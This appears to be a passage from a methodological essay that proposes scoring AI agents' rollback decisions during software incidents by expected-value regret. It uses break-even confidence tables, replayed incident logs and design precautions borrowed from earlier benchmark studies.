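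The break-even confidence for a rollback is 95 percent, compared with one third for a quizbowl interruption. An agent that rolled back at one-third confidence would lose an average of 12.3 units each time. An agent that was right 72.5 percent of the time, as Das and Provath's QANTA entry was on its buzzes, would still lose about 4.5 units per rollback.

Now suppose the agent is 80 percent sure that the release is at fault. Before deciding, it can compare servers running the new version with a few that still run the old one. This check is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the release is at fault, and the delay costs 0.1 units. The table shows how the best decision changes with the cost of a wrong rollback.

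| Cost of a wrong rollback | Break-even confidence | Roll back now | Check first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.70 | 0.66 | Roll back now |
| 2 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.64 | Check first |
| 19 | 95% | −3.00 | 0.47 | Check first |

In the first row, which has the same ratio of loss to gain as quizbowl, the agent should act immediately. In the last row, acting immediately with the same confidence would be reckless. The middle row might describe a rollback that engineers can quickly reverse. The agent's 80 percent confidence is well above the break-even level there, but the check is still worth running.

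If the check points to the release, the agent's confidence rises to about 99 percent, and the agent should roll the release back in all three cases. If the check points elsewhere, confidence falls to 17 percent, and the agent should leave the release in place.

### Replaying incident logs

Researchers could test this decision by replaying the logs of past incidents whose causes engineers later established. The agent would receive progressively longer prefixes of each log, as in a tossup. After each prefix, it would state the most likely cause and its confidence, then choose to roll back, leave the release alone or gather more evidence. Each incident would appear with several stated costs for a wrong rollback, such as the three in the table, and once with no stated cost. Each version would have to start in a new conversation so that the agent could not remember its decisions from the others.

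The incidents should include many that the release did not cause, because otherwise an agent that always rolled back would score well. The decisive evidence should also come early in some logs and late in others. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) took a similar precaution in a set of 1,661 conversation states, labelled by whether the user had supplied enough information. In 21 percent of the conversations, the information was complete from early on, so a model couldn't rely on the turn number alone.

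In one version of the test, "gather more" would reveal the next part of the log. In another, the agent would choose which server, chart or record to inspect. Comparing the two would show how much of the agent's difficulty came from choosing evidence and how much from deciding when to stop.

The second version needs an answer for every reasonable request, including requests that the original engineers never made. Nori and colleagues first answered such requests with "Not Available", but this revealed which tests were off the expected diagnostic path. They then switched to invented results that fitted the case, and physicians who reviewed 508 replies flagged only eight as potential problems. For software incidents, complete stored records would be safer, because a model with access to the cause may reveal it in the results it invents.

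The score should compare each choice with the best one available at the time. Let $Q_t(a)$ be the expected value of action $a$ after prefix $t$, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. If the agent chooses $a_t$, its loss from that choice is

$$\text{regret}_t=\max_a Q_t(a)-Q_t(a_t)$$

In the last row of the table, rolling back now has a regret of about 3.5 units, even if the release later turns out to be at fault. In the first row, checking has a regret of less than 0.05. A reckless decision that happens to succeed would therefore receive a much larger penalty than a slightly overcautious one.

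The difficult part is estimating $Q_t(a)$ without hindsight. Researchers could create artificial incidents with known probabilities and calculate the best decision exactly. For real incidents, they could ask experienced engineers to judge each prefix without seeing the rest of the log, or estimate the probabilities from many similar cases. Both methods would leave some doubt about close decisions, but they could still identify clear mistakes, such as a rollback at 60 percent confidence when the break-even point is 95 percent.

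Adding up the gains and losses would require many more incidents than measuring regret. Suppose an agent makes 100 rollbacks and each has a 95 percent chance of being right. The true average gain is zero, but the measured average has a standard error of about 0.44 units, which is large when a correct rollback gains only 1. Regret avoids most of this noise because it doesn't depend on how each incident turned out.

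Researchers should also replay some incidents with a larger limit on the number of checks. In the study with the broken search tool, some agents looked successful under the original limit but answered later when the researchers doubled it. An agent that responds to the evidence should roll back at about the same point in the log under either limit, unless the extra checks are worth waiting for.
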